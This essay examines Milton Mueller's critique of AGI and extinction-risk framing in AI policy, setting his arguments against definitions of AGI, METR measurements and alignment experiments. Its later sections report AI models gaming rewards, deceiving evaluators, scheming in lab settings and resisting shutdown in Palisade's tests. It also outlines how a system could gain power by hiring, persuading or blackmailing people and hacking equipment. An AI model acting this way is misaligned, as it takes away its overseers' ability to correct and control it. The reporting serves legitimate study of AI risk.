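# Milton Mueller's critique of AGI and existential-risk framing in AI policy

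## Who Milton Mueller is and what the critique claims

Milton Mueller is a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech who studies internet governance, or who makes the rules for the internet across national borders. Since 2024 he has argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, is a myth, and that fear of it has led governments to regulate AI badly. The fear is of existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. Mueller calls people who expect extinction "doomers". His opponents include many AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. Some of them think extinction is possible but don't expect it.

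### From the telephone to the internet

Mueller's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School and a history of manual telephone switching between 1878 and 1898, both from 1989. He later wrote books on telephone monopoly and deregulation. In an interview with Justin Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*, Mueller recalled the 1980s, when governments broke up or privatized the national telephone monopolies and let competitors in. He thought the change was comparable to the shift from feudalism to capitalism and decided to follow it, which led him to the internet.

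There he spent some twenty years on the fight over who should control the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that has overseen the internet's domain names since 1998. For years the US government had final authority over ICANN, and Mueller wanted the government out. He also wanted elections for ICANN's board, but lost that argument when ICANN abolished them. When the Obama administration moved to give up its authority, Senator Ted Cruz and others objected that Russia and China would take over and censor the internet. The handover went ahead, and Mueller served on the group that coordinated it. He told the story in the book *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025).

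That episode already contains much of the later critique of AI policy: a global infrastructure that no single state can govern, rival states that will not govern it together, and alarm about security that becomes a reason to keep state control. Mueller told Hendrix that states cause many of the problems people now ask them to solve. He said about AI, "it's just the digital ecosystem."

Mueller co-founded the Internet Governance Project (IGP) in 2004 and directs it. The project moved with him from Syracuse University to Georgia Tech. According to IGP's *About Us* page, its professors, postdoctoral researchers and students publish scholarly work and take their own proposals to the United Nations, US agencies, the European Commission and ICANN. Mueller describes IGP as both a research and an advocacy group, so its commentary comes from a participant in the debate.

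In January 2026, a Georgia Tech news item reported that in four decades of studying information technology policy, Mueller had never before seen a technology hailed as a harbinger of doom. It also quoted him as saying that computer scientists "often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology." That may be true, but Mueller's own experience lends much more weight to his claims about regulators, markets and states than to claims about what machines can do or will be able to do, which have to be judged on their arguments.

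### The warnings of 2023

Two public documents set off the debate that Mueller joined. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked AI developers in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time are called frontier models, and an agreed halt or slowdown in developing them is called a pause, or moratorium. In the letter, the institute asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization, and also raised concerns about propaganda and the automation of jobs. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* reported a suspicion that Elon Musk, a prominent backer of the pause who was about to start an AI lab, wanted time to catch up.

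In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Neither document explained step by step how software would cause human extinction, and the statement was too short to include such an explanation. Critics had to find the reasoning before they could dispute it, and Mueller spends most of his first paper on the subject looking for it.

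### The texts in order

In *The Myth of AGI*, a 20-page IGP white paper from May 2024, Mueller (2024) reviewed writing on AGI in computer science, economics and philosophy to identify the assumptions behind the extinction claim. He argued that this claim was largely responsible for the urgency around AI governance, and that the claim rested on three connected fallacies.

Two months later, in the conference paper *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) turned from AGI to the term "AI" itself and argued that it does not usefully name anything governments could govern. He made the same argument in "It's Just Distributed Computing: Rethinking AI Governance", published in *Telecommunications Policy* in early 2025. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in December 2025, he returned to the subject of the white paper and kept its subtitle almost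 word for word.

Mueller's two 2025 articles defend separate theses, and one could accept either and reject the other. In the *Telecommunications Policy* article, he argues that AI is not a distinct thing to regulate. In the *Journal of Cyber Policy* article, he argues that AGI is not a real danger. Some web pages attach the title of one article to the journal of the other, but Mueller's Georgia Tech profile page lists both correctly.

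IGP has tried to spread both. In October 2024 it held a 30-person workshop titled "Does AI Need Governance?" According to its summary (Internet Governance Project, 2024), the attendees agreed that the threat of human extinction should no longer justify public policy on machine learning. This is weak evidence of a wider consensus, since IGP convened the meeting and wrote the summary, and at least one speaker had argued from the opposite assumption.

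### AI as distributed computing

In the *Telecommunications Policy* article, Mueller starts from the premise that "artificial intelligence" is a label for a highly varied set of machine learning applications, not a single technology. These programs take their behavior from patterns in data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. All of them run on distributed computing, in which many connected machines share the work. Mueller calls the resulting worldwide system the digital ecosystem and divides it into four components: computing devices, networks, data and software. A chatbot needs all four: processors in a data center, a network to reach its users, a large amount of digitized text, and a program that has extracted the patterns in that text.

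In Mueller's view, AI is something distributed computing has always done to some degree, in primitive forms since the 1950s. *Rethinking AI Governance* argues that scientists in the 1940s already knew computing had the potential for automatic control and machine learning. Mueller attributes progress since then to improvements in all four components together, and he sees no point at which ordinary computing stops and AI begins.

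Three short historical case studies are meant to show that machine learning applications have operated on a large scale since the rise of the internet, and that they raised the same public worries that people now attach to AI. The argument is that if these worries came before large language models (LLMs, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots), then the growth of the digital ecosystem caused them, not LLMs. In the conference paper, Mueller claims that every problem attributed to AI had already arisen as the internet and other forms of computing evolved.

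Mueller takes five recent proposals for governing AI, matches each with the components it would have to control, and finds that effective authority over AI would require control of all four components. "Governing AI" would then mean governing computing as a whole. He prefers to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in medicine or cars, rather than AI models themselves. The Internet Governance Project has also raised the issue of vocabulary in official settings, writing in comments to India's information technology ministry that "advanced machine learning" would be the more accurate term.

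AI's continuity with earlier computing supports the claim about boundaries. If AI uses the same chips, cables and data as everything else, regulating it will also affect other computing, and anyone who proposes controls on AI should explain the side effects. But continuity does not show that new capabilities bring no new risks, because a technology can develop without a break and still become able to do something that matters a great deal.

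The closest thing to a direct exchange on this took place at the October 2024 workshop. Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, described how control over the distribution of that power could decide which AI systems get built. The Internet Governance Project noted that the proposal assumed AI applications grow more dangerous as computing power increases. It replied that computing power has grown exponentially for more than 50 years, and that until recently everyone thought this was a good thing.

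The reply is fair against anyone who thinks growth in computing is dangerous in itself. It does not settle Heim's question about what systems can do after much more growth, because fifty harmless years are evidence only about the capabilities that existed in those years.

IGP's own commentary includes a case where a difference of degree mattered for policy. Programs that search other programs for flaws have existed for a long time, so a frontier model that does the same is continuous with them in Mueller's sense. Yet in June 2026 the Internet Governance Project (2026) conceded that the ability of Anthropic's model Claude to find software vulnerabilities "does pose real cybersecurity risks," and two months later it had no doubt that this ability lay behind a new presidential order on reviewing frontier models. Mueller could answer that cybersecurity is an old field of digital governance with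 its own institutions, and that more flaws mean more work for them, not a new kind of problem. This seems a reasonable answer for software flaws.

It is harder to apply to the risk that most worries AI safety researchers. The history of the internet includes many disputes over privacy, copyright and disinformation, but no episode in which people lost control of a capable autonomous system, so case studies from that history cannot show that the problem is old or that it is imaginary. The distributed-computing thesis therefore does not address the starting point of the extinction argument, and Mueller needs the other article to do so.

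### Three alleged fallacies and two alleged harms

In the December article, Mueller sets out the three fallacies he first identified in the white paper. Limitless generality is the idea that a machine could have a humanlike "general intelligence" that extends to any task. Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing to human-built machines their own goals, desires and instinct for self-preservation. Omnipotence is the assumption that superior calculating ability would give an AGI unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions.

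The dispute over anthropomorphism also involves alignment gaps, which are differences between what a system's designers want it to do and what it does. One common form is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training without doing the intended task. Both sides agree that these gaps occur. Mueller regards them as faults in the instructions, which engineers can correct, and told Georgia Tech that they occur "in all kinds of contexts, not just AI." Companies, for example, find ways to satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose.

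Mueller argues against an AGI that is "all-powerful" and fully autonomous, which is much more than a machine that equals humans at most intellectual work. An argument that no machine could be omnipotent may be sound without ruling out the lesser machine or its risks. AI safety researchers can say that their case never required unlimited power, only enough to cause a catastrophe, and Mueller can reply that extinction is an extreme outcome that milder premises do not establish. Much of the disagreement is about how much capability and independence a catastrophe would require.

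Mueller makes this critique because he thinks belief in an all-powerful AGI harms policy in two ways. It pushes governments toward precautionary rules on the design and production of every AI application, which draws attention away from the less dramatic but realistic risks of particular uses and users. It also encourages governments to seek control over the entire digital ecosystem, at the expense of competition and innovation and to the benefit of whoever holds the central power. This second argument depends on the distributed-computing thesis, because controls on AI would spread that far only if AI has no clear boundary.

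### The commentary of 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) summarized the report as warning that this could arrive within two years and calling on the major laboratories to slow down or pause. The Internet Governance Project (IGP) responded within days by restating its case. It wrote that three years after the first call for a pause, machine learning had spread and improved and "humans are still around." It added that most doomers had retreated from predicting extinction to predicting the end of all jobs, while US unemployment stood at 4.3%.

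Neither remark has held up well. People survived the models of 2023 to 2026, but that is weak evidence against a warning about more capable successors. By August, IGP itself was describing a July letter from 1,324 employees of AI companies as a revival of the fears of 2023, which undercuts the remark about a retreat. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives; Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Such estimates are judgments rather than measurements, but they show that some of the people who build frontier models still hold the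 position Mueller set out to refute in 2024.

The Internet Governance Project (IGP) responded to the new wave partly with ridicule. Its autumn post "The Prophet of the Machine Apocalypse" compared the engineer who quits a laboratory over extinction to a monk solemnly leaving Rome. IGP had published a more substantial reply in August. *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that policy swings between two stories, one in which AI may destroy humanity and one in which the United States must beat China to it. The post recommends a third, in which AI is one of many expressions of the global digital ecosystem and is limited, like any other industry, by costs, competition and users' choices. It ends with the premise of the *Telecommunications Policy* article, that governing AI is "just like Internet governance."

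## The theoretical case: can general intelligence be defined, and would it bring unlimited power?

Mueller's case against generality starts with the lack of an agreed threshold between AGI and existing AI. Chatbots already translate, write code and summarize contracts, and nobody has settled how many more tasks a program would have to do, or how well, to count as AGI. It is therefore unclear how to test a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030, or when a law about AGI would apply.

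Definitions of AGI usually set the threshold by comparing the machine with a human. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Mueller objects that human intelligence is itself an unclear standard. Georgia Tech's account of the research also attributes part of the dispute to the lack of an agreed definition. People differ greatly in ability, and nobody can do more than a small share of what humans can do collectively, so "human-level" could mean an average adult, a specialist or all specialists together.

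Mueller also doubts that a machine could become general by teaching itself, because self-teaching needs a clear measure of success and open-ended tasks lack one. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, which worked because the rules of chess determine who has won. A machine that practiced running a company by itself would have nothing to learn from, because no rule determines whether it has done well. Mueller thinks human generality comes from being alive. Living things have to feed themselves and avoid danger, and these needs give them a reason to learn whatever their circumstances require.

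These points address different questions. The missing boundary is a problem of definition. The claim about self-teaching is a prediction about engineering that experience could prove wrong. The claim about life may explain why humans learn so many things, but it rules out a broadly capable machine only if machines cannot become broadly capable in some other way.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

One proposed definition avoids the human yardstick altogether. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

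$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. An environment, μ, is whatever the agent acts on, such as a game of chess, and it returns observations and a numerical reward. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, so an environment with a description ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. E is the set of all environments that a program can describe and that respect the cap on reward. Σ adds up the weighted results over E, and the total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

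Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have worked, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. Generality can therefore be defined exactly, and in this sense it is a matter of degree and is not limitless.

Nobody can yet use the formula to determine whether a given system is an AGI. It sets no threshold, and nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is not computable. The score also depends on the reference machine, roughly the programming language used to measure program length. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this choice can reverse the ranking. Any computable rule of behavior scores close to the maximum under some reference machine, while AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter designed to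 be the most intelligent possible, scores close to the minimum under some. Their proof puts heavy weight on an environment that gives no further reward once the agent departs from an arbitrary rule. An agent that follows the rule then scores very well, however foolish the rule is. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective."

The definition has another gap, of the kind Mueller would look for. Every environment in the formula comes with a reward, so the definition measures how well an agent pursues a given standard of success. It doesn't specify where that standard would come from for an agent running a company.

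### Definitions with a human yardstick

Later definitions went back to comparing machines with people. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. The chatbots of 2023 already counted as AGI under one of them, which requires only breadth. They did not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. These conflicting definitions support Mueller's view that the term is unsettled.

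Morris and colleagues responded by replacing the single threshold with a scale. They rate a system on its breadth and on its performance against adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent AGI" would reach at least the 50th percentile of those adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert AGI" the 90th and an "Exceptional AGI" the 99th, while a superintelligence would outperform everyone. They placed the ChatGPT of 2023 one step below "Competent," at "Emerging." They modeled the scale on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, which are useful even though no natural line separates an assisted car from an autonomous one. But they conceded that classifying systems unambiguously would require a standard set of tasks, which did not exist.

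*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It supplies a set of tests for these skills, borrowed from the psychology of human intelligence. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models. The tests cover ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, which count for 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

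That zero gives some support to Mueller's point about living things, which keep learning from experience. It also shows how much the total depends on the weights. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared 80%, GPT-5's score would fall to about 51%; if memory storage were left out, it would rise to 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% with no long-term memory would be badly impaired.

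A later review, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), credits this approach with a century of test construction and a precise comparison group. It also finds that the definition leaves out autonomous action without stating whether good answers to prompts are enough, an ambiguity that matters for policy. A system that answers questions brilliantly when asked and one that works unsupervised for a month could get the same score, although they pose very different risks.

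Google DeepMind has since changed how it measures progress toward AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes ten mental faculties and compares machines with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Legg, who coined the term AGI in 2001 without knowing of an earlier use, is an author of both this paper and *Levels of AGI*. Burnell and colleagues write that there is "no clear framework" for measuring progress toward AGI and that existing tests are not good enough, especially for attention, learning and social understanding.

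In under three years, leading researchers have measured machines against skilled adults, well-educated adults and adults with a secondary education. Mueller is right that the standard is unclear, and a government would be unwise to write "AGI" into a statute without a list of tests. But an unclear standard doesn't make AGI a myth, just as disagreement about when middle age begins doesn't mean that people don't age. These definitions also all describe a finite set of abilities, so none includes the limitless generality that Mueller attacks.

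### Risk arguments without the word

Many arguments for severe risk don't depend on a definition of AGI. A typical one rests on four assumptions: companies will build systems better than most people at planning, programming and persuasion; they will let these systems act for long periods with little supervision; some systems will pursue aims their designers did not intend; and people will fail to stop them in time. One can dispute each assumption, and the third is largely a matter for experiment, but none requires a machine that can do everything.

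Hendrycks and colleagues list kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could design and produce a dangerous new pathogen. "Cyberwarfare AI" could run complex attacks on power grids or banks. "Self-sustaining AI" could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence, and "recursive AI" could do all the work of creating a better successor. Morris and colleagues add that the order in which abilities arrive matters, and that a system that is strong at chemical engineering but weak at ethical reasoning may be dangerous well before it is general.

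It would partly help Mueller's case if safety researchers stopped using the term "AGI". They would have to say which ability worries them and at what level, and some of their answers would resemble the specific uses he already wants governments to regulate, such as asking a model for help with a pathogen. Self-sustaining and recursive AI are harder to regulate by application, because the danger would lie in what the system could do without a user.

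### Self-teaching in 2026

Mueller's claim that AI needs a clear measure of success to teach itself has faced a demanding test since his article appeared. In 2026 a single OpenAI model produced results on hundreds of mathematics problems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and adjusts, has driven the gains in mathematics and coding, where computers can check the answers. The method is harder to use where nobody can define success exactly, or where success takes a long time to show.

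The mathematical results are remarkable, but they meet Mueller's condition. A proof is right or wrong, even when a human has to check it, so a model can attempt millions of problems in training and learn from the attempts that succeed.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has tried to look beyond tasks of this kind. Its main measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's original tasks, this horizon doubled about every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, Newsroom America reports, but the gains were clearest where a computer can check the answer. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns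 that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and has no automatic score, and that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

METR also set tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap between checkable and uncheckable work, much as Mueller would predict. One round of tests cannot show whether the gap will last. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised by the shortfall, said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

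The inference from Mueller's condition to narrowness is also flawed, because training on one narrow measure of success can produce broad ability. Language models first learn by predicting the next word of a text, and success is easy to measure by comparing the prediction with the actual word. To predict words well across law, medicine and cookery, a system has to learn a good deal about all of them, without anyone having to define success in each field. Developers then train models further on human ratings of their answers, which provide a rough score for open-ended work. Models can learn to exploit such a score through reward hacking, so the results may be unreliable, but models can still learn from an unreliable score.

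The question matters most for recursive self-improvement, since a machine that helps build its successor would not need to be good at everything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's view that most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing research. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also thought much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

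Much AI research produces results that can be checked, such as whether code runs or a new training method lowers the error rate. Choosing which idea deserves a year of work is much harder to score. If such choices continue to require human judgment, Mueller's condition would limit how far AI research can go without people. It has not stopped AI from speeding up the parts of the research that machines can already do.

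### Machines, electricity and rivals

Mueller argues that even a very capable system might lack power over the world, and that to assume otherwise is what he calls the fallacy of omnipotence. A program needs machinery to act on matter, electricity to run and a supply of chips to replace the ones that fail, and each of these depends on a long chain of mines, factories and workers. An AI that killed the people who run power stations would soon lose its own electricity. It would also be constrained by the limits of computation and by the many companies and states that would use their own AI systems to resist an aggressor.

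AI's dependence on people is a strong argument against scenarios in which a new system wipes out humanity within days of being switched on. It is a weaker argument against a slower scenario, in which companies themselves automate the mines, factories and power stations because it is profitable. This might end the dependence without any machine having to seize anything.

Rival AI systems offer protection only if they are independent. Thousands of copies of the same model, or several models with similar training, could share a fault and fail together. Competition between powerful systems could also seriously harm bystanders, as wars between evenly matched states have.

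### Paperclips and prices

In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips becomes so capable that it turns the Earth, including its people, into paperclips. An economist might object that nobody values the billionth paperclip as much as the first, and that rising prices would stop production long before the steel ran out.

Suppose the machine weighs the value of each clip against its cost. If every clip is worth 5 cents to it and costs 1 cent to make, it will keep going. But as it buys up steel, the price rises, and it stops when a clip costs more than 5 cents. Rising prices stop it sooner if each additional clip is worth less than the last. If the first clip is worth 10,000 cents, the second 5,000 and the nth 10,000 divided by n, the machine stops after 10,000 clips when each costs 1 cent, and after 1,000 when each costs 10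 cents.

Bostrom's machine is different because its only goal is to make clips. It values money only as a means of making more of them, so it has no reason to stop while it can still pay for wire. Declining marginal value wouldn't stop it, because although the 10,001st clip may add very little, the machine has no other use for its resources. It would stop on its own only if extra clips became worthless at some point, or if it also valued something that production destroys.

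How much the machine values each additional clip does matter when it has to take risks. Suppose it has a million clips and could try to seize a steelworks, with an even chance of tripling its stock or losing everything. If every clip counts equally, the attempt is worth 1.5 million clips on average, so the machine makes it. If value grows only with the square root of the number of clips, keeping the million is worth 1,000 and the gamble is worth about 866 on average, so the machine declines. Giving systems goals of this second kind would make some dangerous gambles less attractive to them.

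Prices limit how many paperclips a single-minded machine can make as long as it has to pay them. It has to pay only if owners can refuse to sell, banks can detect fraud, and police can stop theft. These institutions restrain companies fairly well, even though companies pursue profit without any natural stopping point. That is a reasonable argument for the Internet Governance Project's view that costs and competition will limit AI as they limit any industry. But the existence of prices doesn't settle whether the same institutions could restrain a system that was better at fraud and hacking than the people guarding against it, which is the point in dispute.

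### How low is the limit on computation?

Physics does set a floor under the energy cost of ordinary computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin (27°C) this gives:

$$1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

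No conventional computer at that temperature can use less energy per erasure, so a limited supply of energy cannot support unlimited computation. But the minimum is extremely low. One joule, about the energy needed to lift an apple by a meter, is enough for some 350 billion billion erasures.

Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, uses up to 700 watts and performs about a million billion arithmetic operations a second, which works out to roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, that would be about 250,000 times the minimum. The limit also applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle use less.

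The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence at that power. Landauer's limit gives no reason to think that this is the most intelligence 20 watts can support, let alone the most that a data center with a million times as much power could. Other limits are more restrictive in practice. Some problems would take impossibly long to solve by any known method, and no amount of thought makes it possible to forecast the weather months ahead from imperfect measurements. These are good reasons to reject the idea of an all-knowing machine, but humans face the same limits and have still acquired a great deal of power over other species.

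### Power through people, money and networks

AI safety researchers can accept all these constraints and still reply that a system would not need its own factories. People with no unusual physical strength run armies and companies by giving instructions that others carry out. A system with internet access and money could hire people who did not know who they were working for, persuade or blackmail others, and break into computers that control physical equipment. It could then use the supply chains that Mueller treats as an obstacle, since the people who run them already act on emails and payments.

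Mueller's constraints would still apply at each step. Workers can refuse, a bank can freeze an account, and the operator of a data center can cut the power. A system that depends on others has to avoid alarming them, possibly for years, and human conspirators rarely manage that. A machine's chances would depend partly on how much people had already entrusted to it. A system that runs a firm's payments and network security has many more openings than one that only drafts its emails.

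Indirect power also makes some outcomes much easier to achieve than others. Shutting down a country's electricity for a month would take far less than omnipotence. Killing everyone would mean reaching scattered populations on every continent, and a system that still needed human workers would destroy the support it depended on. That dependence would not deter a machine that did not value its own survival, or a person who used a machine to design a pathogen.

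## The evidence from experiments and systems in use: do AI systems pursue goals of their own?

Mueller sees no reason to expect that a powerful machine would do harm on its own initiative, and he calls that expectation the fallacy of anthropomorphism. According to Georgia Tech's summary of his research, AI always works toward a goal that people have set, such as a prompt typed into ChatGPT. AI safety researchers generally agree that machines don't start out with a survival instinct, but they argue that training could give a machine a goal its developers never intended, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to stay switched on.

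### How a machine could acquire an unintended goal

Developers train modern AI models to score well rather than writing goals into them, and several different goals can produce the same high score. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game, rewarding it when its character got past obstacles and reached a coin, as they intended. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character often ignored the coin and ran to the far right anyway, which showed that the program had learned something other than what the researchers had rewarded.

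Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann extended this reasoning to much more capable systems in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They argue that a model trained by methods like today's could learn goals that conflict with its developers' and reach far beyond its training tasks, and that it might behave well during training simply because good behavior earns reward. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training with evolution, which favored people who passed on their genes but produced people who invented contraception. They conclude that nobody can predict what a superintelligence built with present methods would pursue, and that it would probably kill everyone.

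Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that having a goal can lead an AI system to protect itself. A robot built only to play chess, for example, would resist being switched off unless its designers took precautions, because it can't win games while it is off. More money and more computers would also help it win.

A simple count shows why so many goals might have this effect. Suppose a machine can either switch off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If goals rank the ten outcomes at random, one goal in ten puts switching off first, and the other nine favor staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). But the proof applies to machines that find the best possible plan, and its result is about the whole range of possible goals. We can infer little from it about any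 particular model, because real systems plan imperfectly and developers don't pick goals at random.

### Laws, contracts and schools

Mueller replies that instructions go wrong in all areas of life. A law can encourage the conduct it was meant to prevent, a contract can leave out an important case, and a school judged on exam results can drill its pupils for the exam. People don't treat such failures as evidence that laws or contracts have minds. They change the rule when they see the bad result, and Mueller thinks computer scientists can reprogram a faulty machine in the same way.

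OpenAI's experience in April 2025 fits this account well. An update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, partly because the company had started training it on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

Correction of this kind works if somebody notices the fault, can still change the system, and does so before the damage is permanent. Mueller's comparison with law is less reassuring than he suggests, because lobbying by the people who profit from them keeps some tax loopholes open for decades. A machine with a reason to avoid correction would pose a similar problem. Experiments can test whether any existing machine has such a reason.

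### A boat and a robot arm

The boat comes from an experiment that OpenAI described in 2016. Its researchers trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and steered the boat in circles to hit them. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. Georgia Tech's summary correctly calls this a glitch in the reward structure.

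In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to grasp an object. Human evaluators watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better attempt. The arm learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge, and this solved the problem.

Both cases are reward hacking, and neither is a reason to attribute desires to a machine. But they differ in a way that matters for Mueller's argument. Anyone watching the screen could see that the boat was not racing, whereas the arm's failure looked like success to the people whose feedback was training it. More of the same feedback would have made the arm worse, and someone with a better view had to correct it.

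The coin experiment fits Mueller's explanation less well, because he attributes such behavior to inconsistent instructions and the reward in the experiment was consistent. The experiment does support his optimism about fixing such behavior, because Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by moving the coin in a small share of the training levels. They could do this because they knew what the program had failed to learn. Researchers studying scheming, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developers', have produced deception in laboratory settings, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* and Fortune (2026).

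### Palisade's shutdown test

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, ran the experiment closest to Omohundro's prediction. Its researchers gave models simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. In one version, they also told the models to allow the shutdown. By Mueller's account, three models in that version avoided shutdown in 12, 7 and 1 of 100 runs, and three others never did. All three that resisted came from OpenAI. Resistance was more common without the instruction to allow shutdown: Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, reports it in 79 of 100 runs for OpenAI's o3, 30 for its codex-mini, 9 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

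Mueller attributes the result to conflicting instructions, since a model cannot both finish the problems and let the computer shut down first. Others raised the same objection at the time, so Palisade tried four clearer wordings, running each model 200 times per wording. Resistance fell but didn't disappear. Codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task." This figure is higher than the original 12% because Palisade had also changed other parts of the test. The change with the largest effect was moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions.

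Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A run counted as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. Even trying to hand in its answers early counted as a failure.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
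| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the problems are finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting when given the priority instruction. Palisade's clearer wordings worked less well in Google's version of the test, so the exact wording matters a great deal. The Google researchers concluded that behavior this sensitive to wording is poor evidence of a survival drive. They thought it was better evidence of the risk of accidents, because users can't foresee every situation in which their instructions might conflict.

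A commenter on the Google post objected that the models had treated shutdown as an obstacle to a goal, as Omohundro's argument predicts. The commenter argued that a clear instruction outweighs that reasoning without removing it, and that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers answered that the results could be explained without a general tendency toward self-preservation, because the model had a task and shutdown would have interrupted it.

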